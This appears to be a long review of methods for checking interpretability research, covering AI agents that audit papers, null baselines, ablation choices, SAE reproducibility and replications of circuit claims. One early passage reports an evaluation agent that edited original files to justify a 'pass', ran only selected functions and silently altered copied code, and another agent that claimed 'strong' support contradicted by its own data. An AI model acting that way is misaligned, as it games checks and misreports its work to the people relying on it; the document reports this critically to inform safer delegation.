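|---|---|---|---|
| Report and code, with the ability to run it | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Report only | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |
| Report and code, without running it | Not applicable | 57.2% | 20.0% |

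Bai and colleagues summarise this as a fall from above 80% to about 45% on average, but the size of the fall differed greatly between the groups. For coherence, an evaluator with only the report did almost as well as the full system. The large falls were in reproducibility and generalisability, which are hard to judge without running anything. The restricted versions also answered "fail" too often, so part of the fall came from unfounded "fail" answers rather than missed faults.

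MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes to check an AI-generated output and about an hour for a human-written repository, while people averaged 2.2 hours per output. But it needed supervision. In early runs it sometimes edited the original files to justify a "pass", despite instructions not to, so the researchers restricted its access and tracked every change. It also sometimes ran selected functions instead of the whole program, or altered the code it had copied without saying so. Anyone who delegates a rerun should keep the original files read-only and compare them with the code the agent actually ran.

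### Did the agent work out the answer or remember it?

In one of the AI-generated outputs, the research agent tried to find the GPT-2 circuit described in the first section. It reported that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. But in its test, the circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the full model's, so on average the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published finding and repeated it despite its own data.

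Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 (a 2025 model) the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. In each round, the agent studied its latest results, proposed three to five explanations and chose new experiments, such as activation patching. It made about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then compared its explanations with the published ones.

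The agent came fairly close to the published analyses, as did a simpler system in which the same model received a fixed set of results and answered once. But a close match is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, partly because the published analysis may be wrong or incomplete. For example, the "previous-token" label for a head in Pythia-160M is doubtful, as discussed in the first section. An agent that declined to use that label would lose marks for a reasonable conclusion.

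The agent may also already know the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the GPT-2 circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the types of head, their roles and many of their numbers. But during the analysis it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and its explanations gave little sign that it knew the answer, because they mostly avoided the original paper's terms and contained mistakes. It could also guess an explanation close to the published one for another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box.

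To see how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled numbers into the results:

result shown to the agent = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7. The agent was therefore using its data, because an agent that was only reciting from memory would do equally well at every value of α. At lower values, accuracy hardly changed. The agent may have recognised the real pattern through the noise or filled the gaps from memory, and this test can't distinguish between these explanations.

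They also propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what information it passes on. Haklay and colleagues swapped each set separately and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

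distance between two heads = ½ × (√JSD after swapping the first set + √JSD after swapping the second)

They then checked whether heads that the agent had grouped together were closer to each other than to heads in other groups. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group:

score = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. A score near 1 means the groups are clearly separate, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average score over all heads in a circuit, for three of the five circuits tested this way.

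| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 medium, coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA-7B, objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones in every circuit tested, which is some independent support for them. But their best score was only 0.21, so either the heads within a group have somewhat different functions or swapping weights is a crude way to compare them. The test also doesn't check the labels, so exchanging the names "name mover" and "S-inhibition" wouldn't change the score. It can't detect memorisation either, since a remembered grouping scores as well as a discovered one. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept. A more direct safeguard against memorisation is to test an agent on circuits that researchers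 have analysed but not yet published.

### Which checks can people delegate?

AI systems are most useful for finding errors that a person can confirm much faster than they could have found them. Comparing every number in a paper's abstract with its tables is tedious, but confirming one reported mismatch takes a minute. An AI system should therefore give the location of each suspected error and the calculation behind it.

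| Check | What to delegate | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Compare every mention and recalculate with code | Confirm each mismatch in the PDF |
| Equations and proofs | List suspicious steps | Work through each one, expecting many false alarms |
| Figures | Little, unless the model passes a test on a known value | Read the axes, labels and caption |
| Missing information | Compare the paper with a fixed checklist | Decide what else the paper should have reported |
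| Rerunning code | Run it and compare the results | Check that the agent ran the original code |
| Extending a result | Run the new experiment | Decide beforehand what would count as the same result |
| Interpretation | Suggest other explanations | Judge whether the evidence rules them out |

The row on extensions reflects a disagreement in Bai and colleagues' study. To test whether a finding held for a new model, MechEvalAgent sometimes checked only whether the early layers had the same general function, which the human evaluators considered too shallow.

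When an AI checker finds no errors in a paper, readers should become only modestly more confident in it. Suppose that 30% of papers in some group contain a serious error, that the checker finds 60% of these errors, and that people remove all its false alarms. Out of 100 papers, the checker would find the error in 18 and miss it in 12. That leaves 82 papers with no reported error, and 12 of them, or 15%, would still contain a serious one. With the 39% detection rate from *FLAWS*, that share would be 21%.

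## How can an interpretability result be wrong when its numbers are right?

A paper's conclusion can be false even when its quotations are accurate, its arithmetic is right and its code reproduces every published number. The method may find the same structure in a network that has learned nothing. The score may depend on what the researchers put in place of the components they removed. A second training run may produce different features, or another explanation may fit the data just as well. Finding any of these faults takes an extra experiment, so a reader who only checks the text and reruns the code can miss all of them.

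### Would a random network give the same result?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, brought null baselines to the study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's decision. Their reasoning is easiest to follow on a model with two inputs:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

One common kind of saliency map shows how much the output changes when each input changes, which here is w₁ and w₂. If these are 3 and 0.5, the map marks the first input as more influential. Replacing the weights with random numbers, such as −1 and 2, has to change the map. A method that still produces the same map can't be showing what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomised whole networks and single layers, and compared the maps before and after. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review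 of these methods, Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM didn't depend on the model's weights or its training data.

The outcome of this test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version in which each image contained several objects but only one determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed this version because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained model and looked different for a random one. If an image contains only one object, a map may highlight it whatever the model's weights are. A null baseline is therefore most informative on inputs where a trained and a random model should give different results.

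Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. To score a feature, they gave a language model passages on which the feature was active and had it write an explanation of what the feature responded to. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on tokens marked in a set of passages. A score of 0.5 means the judgments were no better than guessing, and 1 means they separated correct from incorrect markings perfectly.

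In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. For example, one feature from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, simulation equipment and running shoes. A random network still receives the same input numbers each time a token appears, and much of that information survives the random layers. An SAE can therefore find a direction for the token, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues also replaced every token's input to a trained model with fresh random numbers, so that a repeated word had different numbers each time, and the scores fell to about chance.

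They then used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has zero entropy. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the random models it was usually lower and did not rise this way. Only the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their explanations well.

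Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs learn something meaningful from trained models. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing meaningful from them. They also allow that the SAEs may have described the random networks correctly, since a random network preserves some structure in its input, though it would be a mistake to attribute that structure to training.

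Researchers can also leave the language model unchanged and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three such baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. One froze the SAE's directions at random values, another froze the patterns that activate its features at random values, and the third let the directions move a limited distance from a random start. The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on four standard measures.

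| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a given concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third baseline matched the trained SAEs on interpretability, but it isn't completely random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. A direction can meet that condition and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept it was originally unrelated to, so some of this baseline's success may come from real learning.

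Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version, where some directions occurred far more often than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly found the common directions. This kind of test complements a null baseline because it shows whether a method finds structure known to be there.

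*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the null baseline into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis did not correct for the number of tests. If researchers test 10,000 points and accept a 5% risk of a false positive at each, they should expect about 500 false positives.

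The paper's test runs the same method on many random networks and counts how often they do as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If 7 out of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08. The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights, probably because words such as "terrible" remain recognisable after passing through random layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech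 instead, only those on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

The paper notes that 20 random networks are enough to reach p = 0.048. That holds for one test, but BERT has 12 layers, and testing each layer makes 12 tests. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common one, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042 here. With 100 random networks, p can't fall below 0.0099, so no layer could pass. Reaching the corrected threshold would take at least 239 random networks.

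A trained model can also pass such a test. In another experiment, probes used the activations of Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the numbers it assigns to each token before the first layer. These alone let the probe explain about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Because the random copies kept the embeddings, the comparison measured what the trained layers contributed.

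More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like an average calculated from a sample. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured its errors. They would then estimate and report its uncertainty, for instance by repeating the analysis with different data and seeds. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. This seems fair as long as researchers don't later cite a suggested hypothesis as a finding.

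If a network with random weights scores as well as the trained one, the original result still shows that the information is present in the activations and that the method can extract it. But it gives no reason to think that the trained model learned to compute that information or uses it.

### What do researchers put in place of the parts they remove?

Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off everything outside it, and they must choose what replaces the missing activations. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven published studies, and no two were the same. The studies differed in whether they replaced whole components or single connections, what they replaced them with, and whether they did so at every token.

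One circuit that Miller and colleagues retested is meant to explain how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. When a prompt asks about Phil Simms, the model is correct if it ranks "football" above "baseball" and "basketball". Mean ablation replaces the activations outside the circuit with their average over many prompts. Resample ablation replaces them with activations from one other prompt, here about Babe Ruth, who played baseball.

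As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that the circuit adds 2 to the logit for football, and that the rest of the model adds 3 to the logit for whichever sport the athlete in the prompt plays. If the three sports are equally common, the rest of the model adds an average of 1 to each sport's logit.

| | Football | Baseball | Basketball | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 | 0 | Football |
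| Circuit, mean ablation | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 1 | Football |
| Circuit, resample ablation | 2 | 3 | 0 | Baseball |

The circuit contributes the same amount each time, but its answer is right under only one of the two methods. The methods also gave very different results in the real experiment. When Miller and colleagues ablated the entire model, accuracy was about 33% with mean ablation, the same as guessing among three sports. With resample ablation it was 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% with resample ablation, but did far better with mean ablation.

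Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Mean ablation tests whether the circuit can produce the right answer when the rest of the model gives no useful information about it. Resample ablation tests whether the circuit can still produce the right answer when the rest of the model favours a wrong one. Miller and colleagues add that the 0% doesn't refute the original study, which was meant to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find the whole circuit.

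The choice can change which circuit counts as correct, even in a network whose workings are fully known. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program. For each character in a string, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". Given "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. One connection carries the position of each character to an attention head, which uses it to identify the earlier characters.

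If someone sets that connection's activation to zero, the head no longer receives the positions, so the connection must belong to the circuit. But if they replace the activation with one from another string, the connection looks unnecessary, because the third character is in third place in every string and the swap changes nothing.

Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this network, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. The methods relied on resample ablation or approximations of it, but the researchers had compared the methods' output with the circuit that zero ablation requires. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on single connections and compared the output of all three with the circuit that resample ablation requires. All three methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

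Neuroscientists have had similar trouble with brain lesions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) cites experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a song region in the birds' brains disrupted their singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage there recovered. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself does. Ablating an attention head in a language model can cause the opposite error, because later components sometimes compensate and make the head look less important than it normally is.

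Researchers can check whether a score depends on the ablation method by repeating the test with several methods and reporting every score. Lan and colleagues also recommend repeating activation patching with several sets of prompts. Some choices about ablation follow from the claim. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit described as a set of connections should be tested by cutting connections, and that one specified at particular token positions should be tested by ablating at those positions. Other choices depend on what the circuit is supposed to do. For the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with a name, zero ablation is suitable if the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name. Researchers can use mean ablation instead if they take the prediction of a name as given.

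If different ablation methods give a circuit different scores, the original score still holds for the method that produced it. Miller and colleagues got systematically lower scores for the GPT-2 circuit with resample ablation, so its original score should be reported as "87% under mean ablation".

### Would another seed give the same features?

The seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them across seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models and several types of SAE. Older SAEs, which penalise the total size of the feature weights, were more stable than newer TopK SAEs, which allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once.

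The percentage depends partly on what counts as the same feature. Researchers first calculate the cosine similarity between every direction in one run and every direction in the other. The simplest rule counts a feature as shared if any direction in the other run is similar enough. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) sets this threshold at 0.7. Under this rule, two features can match the same partner. One-to-one matching prevents that by choosing the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. The table gives made-up similarities for two features in each run.

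| | Run B, feature 1 | Run B, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, feature 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Run A, feature 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Both features in run A are closest to feature 1 in run B. Pairing the two most similar features first, at 0.90, leaves a pair with a similarity of only 0.30, for a total of 1.20. The Hungarian algorithm instead produces pairs with similarities of 0.80 and 0.85, for a total of 1.65, and both pass the threshold. In practice, the choice of matching rule can make little difference. When Delisle and Tan switched to one-to-one matching for the most important features in GPT-2, the share that matched changed by less than 0.3 percentage points.

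Each feature also has two directions, one for detecting it in an activation and one for writing it into the reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) matched the two sets of directions separately and checked whether they gave the same pairs. Even when the pairs agree, a feature's best match may point in quite a different direction, so the paper also reports the share of strictly matched features, whose directions are closely aligned.

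One study compared SAEs trained on activations from 5 million to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Google's Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to its level at 500 million. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction could therefore stop training long before the features had settled.

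The 29% is hard to judge without knowing how many features two 500-million-token runs with different seeds would share. If they shared about 30%, as in Paulo and Belrose's example from a different model, then 50 million tokens would be nearly enough, and further training would do little to make features reproducible.

Features from two runs may fail to match and still describe the same part of the model's activations. Suppose run A finds three directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and run B finds (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). The highest similarity between a direction in A and one in B is 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.7 no direction in A matches one in B. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

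Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found something like this in real SAEs, according to both Ghosh and colleagues and Delisle and Tan. Individual features often failed to recur, but the subspaces they spanned (the sets of points they could describe together) largely recurred. The stable features also carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. This suggests that many unstable features are alternative descriptions of the same activations and few are pure noise.

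Delisle and Tan seem to have found the opposite, that the most important features are the least reproducible. They measured a feature's importance by setting its weight to zero and recording how much worse the model's predictions became. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

They trace this to a few extremely large activation values, which make most of the variance lie along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with many combinations of features, and different seeds lead to different combinations. For example, it could reconstruct the activation (10, 0) using one feature along (1, 0) with a weight of 10, or two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a weight of 8.33. The vertical parts of the two features cancel, and their horizontal parts add up to 10.

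Removing one of the two features changes the activation from (10, 0) to (5, 6.67). The horizontal part halves, and a large vertical part appears because the removed feature no longer cancels the other's. The model's predictions get worse, so the removed feature appears very important, but much of the damage comes from the uncancelled vertical part.

Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by adding a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty favours the single feature, whose weight is 10, over the pair, whose weights total 16.7. In GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that matched across runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. This is strong evidence for the explanation because a small change aimed at the suspected cause removed most of the effect.

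The conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues is also smaller than it looks, because the problem mainly affects the very top of the ranking, and only in models dominated by one direction. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the 50 most important features were more reproducible than average. Across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation in every model.

The dominant direction also inflates explained variance, a standard quality score. An SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

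The control for seed dependence is to train several SAEs with different seeds and check whether the feature behind a claim recurs. An average match rate isn't enough, because that feature may be one of the unstable ones. If the feature doesn't recur but its subspace does, the authors can make their claim about the subspace instead. Even if neither recurs, a steering experiment with the original direction is still valid, because the direction changed the model's output whether or not another SAE would have found it. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a practical way of breaking up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. A count of the features for a concept, or a claim that the model has no feature for it, would need support from several seeds.

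### Do other explanations fit equally well?

If two explanations predict the same result in every test, running more seeds or collecting more data can't show which is correct. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example using a network small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1.

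Suppose a researcher proposes that A alone is the circuit, tests this by setting B to zero, and finds that the output still equals X every time, which is perfect faithfulness. A second researcher proposes B alone, sets A to zero, and gets the same score. A third proposes A and B together and also gets that score. If X is 1 half the time, an empty circuit is wrong half the time, so the test can reject the empty circuit but can't choose among the other three.

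Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between A and B, because they are the same size and play identical roles. It also rules out the circuit containing both, as the minimality condition discussed earlier would, even though only that circuit describes the whole network.

Researchers can distinguish the three proposed circuits by forcing one component to a chosen value and comparing the network's output with each circuit's prediction. If a circuit leaves out that component, it implies that forcing the component will not change the output.

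| Test | Full network | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| X = 0, force B to 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, force A to 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, force B to 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |

The wrong predictions, in bold, rule out both single-component circuits. A researcher who ran only the tests in the top two rows would have seen no sign that anything was missing.

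According to the same paper, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Many circuits remained after the researchers required them to be both faithful and minimal. The search could be exhaustive because the networks were small, so the result doesn't show how many such circuits a large language model contains. But large models do have redundant parts, such as the backup heads in the GPT-2 circuit.

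When theories fit the data equally well, scientists routinely prefer the simpler one. This often helps, and the paper accepts it as a legitimate assumption if authors state it, but it can't settle the choice between A and B, which are equally simple. A network may run one particular algorithm whatever researchers can prove, but identifying it still requires evidence that excludes the alternatives.

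To get that evidence, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting which other quantities should change after an intervention and which should stay the same. Showing that a component affects the output is easier than showing what it does, because several explanations of its role may predict the same effect. Experiments are most useful where those explanations predict different results. If a head could be detecting either repeated names or the most recent name, researchers should test sentences in which the repeated name isn't the most recent.

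This can take many interventions. Forcing one component at a time was enough in the example, but a network with more backups may require forcing several at once. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. Running fewer tests doesn't help, because dropping a test can only increase the number of explanations that fit the results.

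When authors can't tell the candidate explanations apart, they can report all the ones that fit, just as they would report a range for an uncertain number. In the example, the original test still supports the claim that A is enough to produce the right output without B, but not the claims that the network normally relies on A alone or that B has no part in the behaviour.

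## What have replications of circuit and feature claims found?

In four documented cases, a second team repeated an interpretability result and mostly saw the same thing as the first. The problems were with the first team's explanation or with how widely it applied.

### How small networks combine permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. The network receives two permutations and has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Five cards have 120 permutations, which gives only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs, so researchers can test a network on all of them.

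Their explanation was that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, or grid of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. The simplest suitable matrix for five cards is a 5 × 5 grid with a 1 wherever a card moves from position i to position j, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying two of these gives the matrix of the combined permutation. If M(a) and M(b) are the matrices of the two inputs, the network scores each possible answer c:

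score of c = trace of M(a) × M(b) × M(c)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal, which here equals the number of cards that c puts in the right position. The correct answer scores 5, and an answer that swaps two of the cards scores 3. The main network used a smaller 4 × 4 version, which lowers every score by one, so the ranking stays the same.

Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence for this. In their main network, two patterns predicted by the theory explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that matched the 4 × 4 product matrices, the network's loss (a measure of its error) rose from 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing.

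In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the experiment with their own code and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where each "matrix" is a single number, 1 or −1. Instead, most neurons seemed to test where a particular object ended up.

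Suppose a neuron tests whether the card that starts in position 5 ends in position 1. The first permutation moves that card to some position p. The second permutation then fills position 1 with whatever card is in position q. The card therefore ends in position 1 only if p and q are the same. The neuron can check this by giving positions 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and computing:

neuron's input = value of q − value of p

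| p | q | Neuron's input | Neuron's output | Does the card end in position 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 2 − (−2) = 4 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 4 | −2 − 2 = −4 | 0 | No |

These neurons output zero when their input is negative, so this one can't distinguish the first row from the last, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and final positions, are enough to identify the permutation. The permutations that pass one test form a coset, which Stander and colleagues named their explanation after.

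The two explanations disagree about how the hidden layer gets its result, but they are hard to tell apart because the 25 entries of the 5 × 5 matrix are the answers to the 25 tests. Both therefore predict that the product matrix will appear in the hidden layer. The output scores don't help much either, since counting the tests on which two permutations agree gives the same ranking as the trace.

Stander and colleagues saw neurons that take only a few distinct values, and pointed out that the matrix explanation doesn't predict this. They also changed the networks in ways their own explanation predicted would help or hurt performance, and the results matched. They discussed the project with Chughtai, and they thank Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

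In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 new networks on permutations of five objects. Every network had the properties that the two earlier teams had seen in single neurons, but neither team had worked out how the neurons combine to give an answer. According to Wu and colleagues, the network learns five evenly spaced vectors, and each matrix only rearranges them. A neuron's value comes from the matrices, as the first team said. Each neuron takes only a few values, as the second team saw, because there are only five vectors.

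The new explanation also accounts for a puzzling result in the original paper. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one kind of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another. A complete circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair of vectors. The common kind needs five vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the rare kind needs ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that prove a minimum accuracy for a network:

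1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which its correct answer beats every wrong one.
3. Calculate the most that the real network could shrink this margin, by scoring the correct answer lower and a wrong answer higher than the idealised network does.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than these two errors added together.

Suppose the margin is 5. If the real network could score the correct answer at most 1 lower and a wrong answer at most 2 higher, a margin of at least 2 remains, so the network must be right. If the two errors could add up to 6, the network may still be right, but the program can't prove it. A false explanation can therefore make the guarantee too low to be useful, but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

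| Program | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Using the new explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Using the coset explanation | 0% | Not given |

The average of 50.4% is misleading because the program's guarantees were nearly 100% for about half of the networks and close to zero for the rest. On inspection, 55 of the 100 networks fitted the new explanation, and their guarantees averaged 91.7%. These 55 account for almost all of the overall average, since 0.55 × 91.7% is 50.4%. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

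The 0% is weak evidence against the coset explanation. The program has to assume the worst case for anything an explanation leaves out, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either, because it leaves out how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

For their better argument against the coset explanation, they repeated the second team's interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. This task has no cosets that a network could use, because 53 is prime, but the interventions still had the same effects.

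| Change to the network | Accuracy on permutations (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Have neurons output the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them is only weak evidence for it, because networks that can't be using cosets also pass them.

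Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue for better auditing. They describe the first two papers as partly correct but "incomparable due to methodological inconsistencies". This description is hard to reconcile with the papers, since both later teams say they used the same task and architecture as the first. The teams disagreed about how the same kind of network worked.

### SAE features and steering in Llama 3.1

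Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet and used some of them to steer the model. Outsiders can't rerun that work because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. In January 2026, another team reported repeating the main results on Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models from Meta, using existing public sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

| | Original | Replication |
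|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 |
| Weights | Closed | Open |
| SAEs | Trained by Anthropic, with up to 34 million features | Existing open-source SAEs |
| Kind of replication | | Extension |

The basic results carried over. The team extracted interpretable features and used features to steer the model. But steering was fragile, and whether it worked depended on the layer, the context and how strongly the team applied the feature. Some features activated in unexpected ways, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

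Some sensitivity to the layer and strength is to be expected from how steering works:

steered activation = original activation + s × d

Here d is the feature's direction, with length 1, and s is the strength. If activations typically have a length of 10 at one layer and 50 at another, then s = 10 adds a vector as long as the activation at the first layer, but only a fifth as long at the second. The same strength could therefore severely disrupt the model's output when applied at one layer and barely change it at the other. A researcher can correct for length, but would still have to find a strength that works and check that it keeps working on new prompts.

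Similar features are hard to label. Suppose two features are both active on passages about fraud, and someone labels one "fraud" and the other "financial crime". Unless some passages activate only one of them, the evidence doesn't support the distinction between the labels. In that case, steering with the "fraud" feature might also change how the model writes about tax evasion.

The team concluded that SAEs give compelling demonstrations in selected cases but are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses. They would prefer researchers to focus on predicting and controlling model outputs. The experiment can't fully support that recommendation, because it changed the model and the SAEs together. The fragility could come from the method, from Llama 3.1 or from these particular SAEs. Training larger SAEs on the same Llama model would show whether these SAEs were the cause.

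The replication weakens the inference, which readers may have drawn, that steering would work as smoothly in other models as it did in Claude, so anyone who wants to use it in another model has to test it there.

### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to make models easier to interpret by training them so that most of their weights are zero. They then pruned the models, searching for a small set of components that can do one narrow task while everything else is ablated. Their main claim was that these weight-sparse models have smaller and more interpretable circuits than ordinary dense models.

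A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work on models trained on short stories. The training code closely followed the original team's released code, but the researcher wrote the code for pruning and designed three new tasks. The tasks were choosing between "he" and "she" to match a name, choosing between "him" and "her" to match the first of two names, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

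The main result mostly replicated. On both pronoun tasks, weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same performance. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. The researcher then tested whether the circuits were faithful to the models they came from, and found several reasons to doubt it.

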